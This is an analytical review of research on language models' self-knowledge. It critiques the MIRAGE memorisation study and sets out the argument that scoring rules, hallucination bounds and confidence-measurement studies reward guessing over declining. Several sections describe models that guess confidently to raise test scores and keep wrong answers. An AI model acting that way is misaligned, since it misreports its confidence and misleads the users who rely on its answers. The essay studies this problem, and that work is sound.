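Kale and Nadadur released *Mirage of Mastery* in June 2025. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model first wrote a "difficult but feasible" task in science, technology, engineering or medicine, with instructions, data and equations. In a second prompt, Kale and Nadadur showed the model its own task and asked whether it was feasible. They used only the tasks for which the model answered yes.

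They then altered each task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another language model, replaced the technical terms with others from the same field. Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a simple program changed the numbers in the data by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order did not matter. Finally, the original model received the altered task and had to solve it or call it infeasible.

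The main score, MIRAGE, is the share of altered tasks that the model rejects:

MIRAGE = (1/m) × Σ (altered versions of task i that the model rejects / n)

Here m is the number of original tasks, n is the number of altered versions of each, and the sum runs over all the original tasks. Each field had 34 original tasks and three altered versions of each, making 102 altered tasks per field and 408 per model.

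A second score, SKEW, measures how often the model gives different verdicts on versions of the same task, including the original:

SKEW = (1/m) × Σ (pairs of versions of task i with different verdicts / all pairs of versions of task i)

The original and three altered versions form six pairs. Suppose a model accepts the original and one altered version but rejects the other two. Its MIRAGE score for that task is 2/3. Its SKEW score is 4/6, because four of the six pairs contain one accepted and one rejected version.

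| Model | Score | All fields | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MIRAGE | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | SKEW | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MIRAGE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SKEW | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large | MIRAGE | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | SKEW | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
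| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MIRAGE | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SKEW | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that a model that changes its verdict "relied on memorization rather than genuine reasoning ability" when it accepted the original. They also say memorisation is especially common in science and medicine, because textbooks in those fields repeat standard terms and problem formats. The table supports this only for science, where three of the four models have their highest MIRAGE score. Mistral's lowest score is in medicine. Each field has only 34 original tasks, so a score near 0.40 has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on how strongly the verdicts on a task's three versions are correlated.

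The main claim is stronger in some versions than in others. In an abstract for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Kale and Nadadur say they found a "causal link" between memorisation and poor self-knowledge. The June 2025 paper describes an "intertwining link" and concludes that models "very likely" draw confidence from known solutions. Kale kept the milder "intertwining link" in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

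### Why rejecting an altered task is not overconfidence

An overconfident model would accept altered tasks and then fail them, but MIRAGE counts the tasks that a model rejects. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model overrated its ability on the altered tasks, and may be evidence that it underrated it.

Suppose a model has memorised the solution to a problem about drug doses but has not learned the method. It correctly reports that it can solve the original problem but not an altered version. Its MIRAGE score is still 1.00, the highest possible. The table below compares it with two other imaginary models.

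| Imaginary model | Altered tasks it accepts | Altered tasks it could solve | Self-knowledge on altered tasks | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised the originals and knows its limits | None | None | Accurate | 1.00 |
| Has memorised the originals and overrates itself | All | None | Overconfident | 0.00 |
| Can derive every answer but distrusts unusual wording | None | All | Underconfident | 1.00 |

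The second model is the kind the argument is about, and it gets the lowest score. A model that extends its confidence from memorised problems to similar ones should accept the altered tasks, but the four real models rejected between 46% and 79% of them. On its face, this result counts against the claim that they extend their confidence in this way.

Kale and Nadadur asked the model only about the task in front of it, so when it called that task feasible, it need not have implied anything about other tasks. They could reply that calling a task feasible claims a general skill, and that rejecting a near copy shows the claim to be empty. To test this reply, they could have asked the model, before showing it any altered version, whether it could solve the same kind of task with different terms and numbers.

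The final prompt asked for a brief solution to every altered task that the model accepted, but Kale and Nadadur did not score these solutions. If most were wrong, the models were overconfident on the tasks they accepted, which would be better evidence for the argument than the rejections are.

Kale and Nadadur also did not measure memorisation directly, for instance by testing whether the models could recite the original tasks. The first prompt told each model to write a task that it could complete "only by extending all your capability", and a new task of that kind may have no stored solution. However, their earlier study, *Line of Duty* (2025), noted that models asked to invent tasks often wrote ones that resembled standard tests. Some of the tasks in *Mirage of Mastery* may have been close to memorised problems, but nobody knows how many.

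### How often verdicts change without any alteration

A model may also change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Suppose a model ignores the task and says "feasible" at random 70% of the time. The experiment includes only original tasks that the model has accepted, so the acceptance rate for originals is 100% by design. The model rejects 30% of the altered tasks, so its MIRAGE score is 0.30 even though it has memorised nothing. The second prompt does not solve this problem, because the random model also confirms 70% of its tasks by chance.

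GPT-4o would score 0.79 by chance only if it accepted 21% of tasks. That rate seems too low for a model choosing its own tasks, so something other than selection probably contributed to the score. The number of tasks that failed the confirmation step would have helped settle this, but the paper does not report it.

The difference in prompts was another possible cause. The confirmation prompt began "You are given a simple task" and asked for a single word. The prompt for altered tasks told the model that it had a strong understanding of its own boundaries, and asked for a solution if it called the task feasible. A model might well be more cautious under the second wording. The original tasks were never run with that prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the alterations.

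*Line of Duty* provides a rough estimate of how often models change their verdicts on unaltered tasks. Kale and Nadadur asked models to write both feasible and infeasible tasks, and later gave 400 of each back to the same model to attempt. They published an accuracy A, the share of all tasks on which the model kept to its first verdict, and a "foresight" F, the same share for the infeasible tasks alone. For infeasible tasks, the model also had to give the same reason. Because the two groups were equal in size, A is the average of F and the share of feasible tasks that the model still accepted. The share of feasible tasks that it later rejected is therefore

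share rejected = 1 − (2A − F) = 1 − 2A + F

For GPT-4o, A was 0.78 and F was 0.74, so the model rejected about 18% of the tasks it had written as feasible. One group of tasks in *Line of Duty* was especially similar to those in *Mirage of Mastery*, because its prompt also asked for tasks close to the limit of the model's abilities. For that group, the same calculation gives much higher figures for two of the models.

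| Model | Unaltered tasks rejected, all kinds | Unaltered tasks rejected, near the limit of ability | Altered tasks rejected (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 18% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 for unaltered tasks, 3.7 for altered) | 32% | 57% | 46% |

The two experiments are not perfectly comparable. *Line of Duty* was not limited to scientific and technical fields, used different prompts, and had no confirmation step to remove some of the tasks on which the models wavered. Even so, ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the MIRAGE score for Mistral and Claude. GPT-4o, however, rejected altered tasks more than four times as often as unaltered ones, a gap too large to be easily explained by inconsistency or selection. Memorisation might explain it, but so might damage to the tasks or a greater sensitivity to wording.

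Smaller models can be even less consistent. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's labels matched its earlier ones 34% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B's 39% of the time, again without any alteration. Its scoring method, taken from *Line of Duty*, counts a changed reason for rejecting a task as disagreement, so the models may have changed their verdicts less often than these figures suggest.

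Trivial changes to a question can also change the verdict on whether a model knows the answer, even though the question still requires the same knowledge. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, examined six methods for reaching this verdict. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question and then says whether its answer is correct. In tests of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, adding spaces to the question changed the verdict on 20% to 25% of questions, and shuffling the answer options changed it on 29% to 37%.

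These results make a changed verdict weaker evidence of memorisation. Memorisation is still possible, since shuffling the options could disrupt recall of a stored question, but extra spaces seem unlikely to do so in a fifth of cases. Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models than Kale and Nadadur and counted changes in both directions, so their percentages are not direct estimates of the error in MIRAGE.

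### Whether the alterations spoiled the tasks

An altered task is a fair test only if it is still solvable and no harder than the original. The alterations in *Mirage of Mastery* could easily have made some tasks unsolvable, and a model would be right to call those tasks infeasible. If a problem gives the probabilities of three outcomes as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising some by 15% and lowering others by 15% can produce probabilities that do not add up to 1. A 15% increase would give an oxygen atom 9.2 protons instead of 8.

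Damage of this kind could also explain why the scores were so high in science. An engineer can choose a slightly longer beam, but many scientific quantities are fixed or depend on one another. This explanation fits the low engineering scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but not their high scores in technology. Only inspecting the altered tasks could show how common the problem was.

Translation may have made some tasks harder too. The pipeline translated the instructions but left the data in English, so a model might have had to match a German term in the instructions with an English label in a table. This extra step is small, but the original tasks were supposed to be at the very edge of the model's ability, where a slight increase in difficulty could change the model's answer from "feasible" to "infeasible", with both answers correct.

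Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the altered tasks by hand and used the results to improve the pipeline. In the 2026 version, Kale adds that experts checked the altered tasks and removed those that had become harder or contained inconsistent data. This would answer much of the objection if the experts were thorough. However, the number of tasks and every score in both tables are the same as in the 2025 version, and the paper does not explain why. The experts may have checked the tasks before the first version, or new tasks may have replaced the faulty ones without changing any score to two decimal places.

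### Errors in the SKEW scores

Some of the published scores cannot be correct. Each task has one original, which the model has always accepted, and three altered versions, so only four outcomes are possible.

| Altered versions rejected | MIRAGE | Pairs with different verdicts | SKEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

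SKEW is always between 0.5 and 1.5 times MIRAGE. This holds for every task, so it must also hold for the averages. Mistral's MIRAGE score in science is 0.96, so its SKEW score must be at least 0.48, but Kale and Nadadur give 0.34. Claude has a smaller discrepancy in technology, where its MIRAGE score is 0.31. Its SKEW score should therefore be at most 0.465, but they give 0.48.

The overall scores are also inconsistent with the field scores. Claude's overall SKEW score is 0.32, but its scores in the four fields range from 0.36 to 0.48, and an average cannot be lower than every number in it. Mistral's overall score is 0.35, but its four field scores average 0.42. Kale repeats all these figures in the 2026 version.

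The MIRAGE totals match the averages of their fields, so the errors are probably in the SKEW scores. These errors affect the paper's conclusion that Mistral and Claude are more stable than the other two models. Replacing the impossible science score with the minimum of 0.48 and averaging the fields again raises Mistral's total from 0.35 to about 0.45 and Claude's to about 0.42. Both are still below the total of about 0.5 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but the difference is much smaller than in the published totals.

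DeepSeek-V3's scores, the only ones that are consistent throughout, allow a further check. Suppose the model had memorised some tasks and could derive the rest, and that it always rejected altered versions of the memorised tasks and always accepted altered versions of the others. Its SKEW score would then be half its MIRAGE score, or about 0.40. If it had instead rejected each altered version independently with probability 0.79, its expected SKEW score would be 0.56. The published score is 0.51, so the model often gave different verdicts on altered versions of the same task, which does not fit a clean division into memorised and derived tasks. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because some altered versions may have resembled the original more than others.

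### Controls that would repair the design

The easiest improvement would be to give each model its original tasks again, under the same prompt as the altered ones. Repeating every judgement several times would show how much of the change is noise. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami already ask for each judgement eight times and use the level of agreement as a training reward. Agreement alone is not enough, since a model that always answers "feasible" would score perfectly on it.

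Researchers could then apply the alterations one at a time. If translation alone accounted for most of the rejections, memorised solutions would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also give one model's tasks to another model. If both rejected the altered versions equally often, the tasks would probably be at fault, although models with similar training data might have memorised the same problems. A program that generates the tasks and computes the new answers, as Xie and colleagues' program did for logic puzzles, would avoid most broken tasks.

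The models should also attempt every task, including those they reject, so that researchers can compare their judgements with their accuracy. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones would encourage them to decline only the tasks they predict they will fail. Ackerman (2026) recommends similar tests, adapted from research on animals that can decline a trial when they are uncertain. Ackerman is concerned that a model can produce convincing statements about itself from memorised text, without any self-knowledge.

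Most importantly, the experiment needs equally hard new problems for comparison, as the example of ten answers at 90% confidence did. It also needs original problems that the model is known to have memorised. Researchers could then calculate

extra overconfidence = (confidence − accuracy on altered versions of memorised problems) − (confidence − accuracy on equally hard new problems)

A result close to zero would mean that memorisation is not the cause. A clearly positive result would support Kale and Nadadur's argument, as long as the new problems use equally familiar terms. Otherwise the model might be responding to familiar wording, as Reder and Ritter's participants did.

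## The case that missing self-knowledge comes from training and scoring

The way developers train and score models is the most likely alternative to memorisation as an explanation for overconfidence. Developers train models to produce answers and compare models mostly by how many answers are right. On this view, a model would misjudge itself even if it had memorised nothing it shouldn't.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Because the three answers differed, the model was probably guessing despite the instruction.

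Their explanation has two steps. Training on text makes some false answers unavoidable, and scoring then encourages models to present guesses as answers.

### Why training on true text still produces errors

A base model learns to give each possible text roughly the probability it has in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well must make certain errors, even if everything it read was true. Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. Half of the test statements are true, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model's own error rate then depends on how often this judge is wrong:

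error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true probability.

Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong about the true half of the test and right about the rest, so its error rate is 0.5. Since δ is zero here, the formula puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, at least. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365. If the model had memorised the birthday, the judge would make no mistakes and the formula would allow the model's error rate to be zero.

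Training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would usually make that change. The theorem still allows for models that make no errors, such as one that always says "I don't know" or one that only recites true documents from its training data. Both would predict new text poorly, but the second shows that pure memorisation prevents hallucination in this theory.

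The theorem explains false answers better than false confidence. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 will almost always name the wrong one, but its low probability correctly shows that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated, so they need the second step of their argument, scoring, to explain poor self-knowledge.

### Facts that appear only once

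No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can only learn the date from its training data. Kalai and Vempala had already studied such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends their result to models that are asked questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

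The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only sighting of their species. About one in five of the next birds should then be of a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing. The predicted errors therefore mainly concern birthdays that the model never read, and it may have perfectly stored those it read once.

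The full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million, but no useful minimum for 10,000.

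The bound also assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about each fact as often as it tends to come up in the training data. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors. The bound applies only to calibrated models, so it does not rule out later training a model to decline to answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

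Memory plays the opposite role here from the one in Kale and Nadadur's argument. The errors come from facts the model has not stored, so storing more rare facts would reduce them. This agrees with Feldman's view that learning systems may need to memorise single examples. But the bound cannot explain every hallucination. Models have often invented book and article references, even though such references usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because neural networks store such lists less reliably than a database does. They also accept that models repeat falsehoods from their training text, such as common misconceptions. Memory does cause these errors, but they do not analyse them formally.

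### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average, and its 30 wrong answers lose no points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than for an answer containing false statements.

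They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering and zero for declining. Answering pays only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects this.)

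| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | Decline |

This calculation proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual rules, but not that these rules made today's models overconfident. Developers also use other tests and can choose to train for caution, and Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different scoring rules and compare them.

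On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors.

When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right. If its original answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without that instruction. GPT-5-mini could therefore tell, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong, but a test that counts only right answers would have encouraged it to guess anyway.

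### Scores when wrong answers cost points

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the same questions twice, once without mentioning the scoring and again with the rules stated, including the credit for declining. The table shows the results for a one-point penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are approximations derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, rules not stated | Wrong | Declined | Score, rules not stated | Score, rules stated |
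|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored higher when the prompt explained the scoring rules, so incentives do affect how often models guess. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero even with the rules explained, so they would have done better by declining every question. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right, or training had given them a habit of answering that the prompt did not override. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not record the models' confidence.

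The models scored better when each answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. With the one-point penalty stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The models' answers evidently contained information about their errors that the models did not use when they answered only once.

A newer model seems to have the same weakness. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, the model declined to answer only about one in twenty of all the questions on the test.

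### Willingness to answer and ability to spot errors

Better scoring can make a model more cautious, but it may not help the model recognise which of its answers are wrong. Signal detection theory treats these as separate quantities. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell two cases apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before committing to an answer. Two doctors who are equally good at reading scans might use different criteria, with one reporting a tumour at the slightest sign and the other waiting for clear evidence.

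*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that changing the rewards in an experiment with people moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Penalising wrong answers is such a change. If scoring were the whole problem, models should already have good sensitivity and need only a stricter criterion.

Cacioli's study of four small models, based on 224,000 answers to factual questions, suggests that the problem goes further. It measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the model's confidence:

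information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before confidence is known, and I(correct; confidence) is the part that confidence removes. On trivia questions, the fraction removed ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3. Most of the uncertainty therefore remained, and no change in the criterion could remove it. In all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology.

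Even so, this limited information was useful. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities raised the Llama base model's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma-2's from 62.7% to 80.1%.

Small differences between these models are unreliable. An earlier version of the study used a scoring program that missed 53% of one model's correct answers, and the corrected program still makes errors. Cacioli also dropped the M-ratio, the measure that Liu, Gani and colleagues describe, because it requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions do not offer.

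In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 larger models whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, and GPT-5.4 did so 28 points more often. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. Models that face broadly similar public tests can evidently differ a great deal in self-knowledge, so the scoring of those tests cannot be the only influence. However, some of these figures depend on very few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only about 17 on the four tasks that Cacioli scored by accuracy.

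In another task, models could decline a question and still receive a quarter of the credit. Sonnet answered 98.6% of the questions directly, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust its strategy. But Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task, so answering almost everything was close to the best strategy.

### Confidence that models share

If a model's confidence came from its own memory or skill, it should predict where that model does better than others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model said yes or no when asked whether it could answer a question, and also attempted the question.

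Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs to see whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. It averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values may not reflect judgements about particular questions, because a strong model that always says yes and a weak one that always says no would also produce a positive tau. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on five of the six sets.

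The exception was a set of mathematics problems on which tau averaged 0.072. Models trained specially in reasoning often solved the problem in their chain of thought before saying whether they could solve it. The relationship appeared mainly when one of these models was paired with a model that lacked such training. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. But trying the problem is a sensible way for a model to judge its ability if someone only wants a reliable answer.

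On factual questions, the models' judgements mostly followed a single scale of apparent difficulty, and each model switched from yes to no at a different point on it. For general knowledge, this scale correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed.

Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per set for the same judgement 20 times. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for three ways of predicting whether the model would be right. The last column comes from a simple classifier whose input was the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence, including signs such as "maybe" and "wait".

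| Questions | Model | Model's own judgement | Average judgement of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
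| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average judgement of all the models was about as good as the model's own, or better, in every case. Part of this advantage may come from averaging, which partly cancels out the mistakes of different models. The classifier beat the model's own judgement in four of the seven cases, so the model's reasoning sometimes contained signs of trouble that its final yes or no did not reflect.

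If confidence reflects how hard a question looks to any model, it does not reflect a particular model's memory or skill. This counts against the claim that a model becomes overconfident because of answers it alone has stored. It is weaker evidence against memorisation in general as a cause of overconfidence, because models from different companies train on much of the same text. The general-knowledge questions came from Wikipedia passages that were probably in most of the models' training data, so the models' shared confidence could come partly from shared memories. Moran and Whiting did not measure what text each model was trained on. Their yes-or-no question also could not capture smaller differences in confidence.

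### Why models are surest of some wrong answers

Kale and Nadadur could accept the argument about scoring and still defend their own. Scoring explains why a model guesses when it is unsure, but not why it is highly confident in some of its wrong answers. The usual scoring rules give the same reward for a lucky guess on an altered riddle as on an obscure birthday. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on the riddle and 40% on the birthday, and gets both wrong. The reward for guessing cannot explain the difference in confidence, but a memorised solution to the original riddle could.

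Kalai and colleagues partly allow for this by listing unfamiliar questions as a separate source of error, but their example, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", is a well-known trick question. A better test of Kale and Nadadur's argument would ask about two pounds of feathers and one pound of lead, because the familiar answer, that they weigh the same, would then be wrong. Neither the once-seen bound nor the scoring argument predicts that a model would be especially confident in that wrong answer.

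Cacioli's battery shows that different models can be confident in the same errors. It included six trick questions about a world of invented words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, yet kept every answer and bet on it. The published scores imply that the other three were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, since each made fewer than six errors on the whole task. The seventeen therefore included all eight models that Cacioli had classed as good at withdrawing wrong answers. A general habit of guessing does not explain why those eight kept their wrong answers on these questions in particular.

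Stored answers do not easily explain it either, because the models had probably never seen questions about those invented words. The models may instead have applied a familiar pattern where it did not fit, as those in McKenna and colleagues' experiment did when the names were hidden.

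## The case that self-knowledge depends on memory

A chatbot asked which sport Michael Jordan plays will answer basketball, but if asked about Michael Batkin, an invented player, it may answer that it doesn't know. To treat the two names differently, the model needs a way to detect that it has stored facts about one and not the other. On a third view of the link, models generally judge what they know by detecting what they have stored. Memory would then support self-knowledge, and a model would misjudge what it knows mainly where its memory is partial.

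This view concerns recall more than memorisation in the strict sense, since a model can learn Jordan's sport without memorising any particular page. The view also implies that a model should judge itself most accurately on the subjects it has stored most fully, whereas Kale and Nadadur expect stored answers to make a model overestimate itself.

### Features for known and unknown names

The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

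They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. They scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A score near 1 means the feature responds almost only to known names, and a score near −1 means it responds almost only to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues picked the features that did best across all four kinds of name. One was active for "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

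To find out whether these features affect what a model does, they strengthened them artificially:

new activity = old activity + α × direction of the feature

where α sets the strength. They had found the features in the base model, but ran this test on the chat version, which post-training had taught to decline some questions. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer questions.

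Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to act on a signal it already had. This fits the argument about training and scoring. Developers may determine how readily a model declines to answer, while the signal from memory influences which questions it declines.

The experiment has important limits. The added activity was about twice as strong as the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so the signal had little effect on what the model said about itself. Most importantly, they had discarded the partly known names, which are the cases where self-knowledge should fail on this view.

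They also looked for features that predict, before the model begins to answer, whether its answer will be right. The best one in a post-trained Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. They had excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so this feature carried some information about upcoming errors, but the model did not use it to avoid them.

### How a familiar name can mislead a model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

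The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

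| Question | Name familiar? | Right answer recalled? | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Suppressed | Correct |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | No | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | No | Suppressed | False |

Karpathy's name activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. Reder and Ritter's participants made much the same mistake when familiar numbers made them feel that they remembered the answer to a multiplication problem.

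The explanation is incomplete and covers only one case. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity. Still, the case shows how a signal that responds to the name rather than to the particular fact could produce false answers about well-known subjects.

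A forum post, *Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes an attempt to find the mechanism in a base model. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "basketball" 3.4% of the time. Doubling the strength of 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin raised this to 12.5%, making "basketball" the most likely completion. But those features probably included some for basketball, so the change may have supplied the answer as well as a signal that the name was familiar.

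Removing the same features from the question about Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30 percentage points, but removing an equal number of random features lowered it by about 29. The experiment therefore did not find a distinct set of features that recognition depends on. The base model also had no default tendency to decline to answer, which makes sense if post-training creates that tendency.

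The same experiment shows another way the signal can mislead. In Arabic, the model's most likely location for the Eiffel Tower was Dubai, at 32%, while its most likely completion for an invented tower had a probability of only 9%. Evidently, a model can recognise a name and still have stored something false about it.

### How a model could foresee its own answers

Features for names cover only questions about particular people and things. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of when a model's confidence should match its accuracy. They measured confidence by asking each question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fell into one group. For most questions, a second language model reduced the replies to short answers and grouped them. For mathematics,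 a program usually extracted the final answer.

The share of replies in the largest group is the model's confidence, and its accuracy is how often the most common answer is right.

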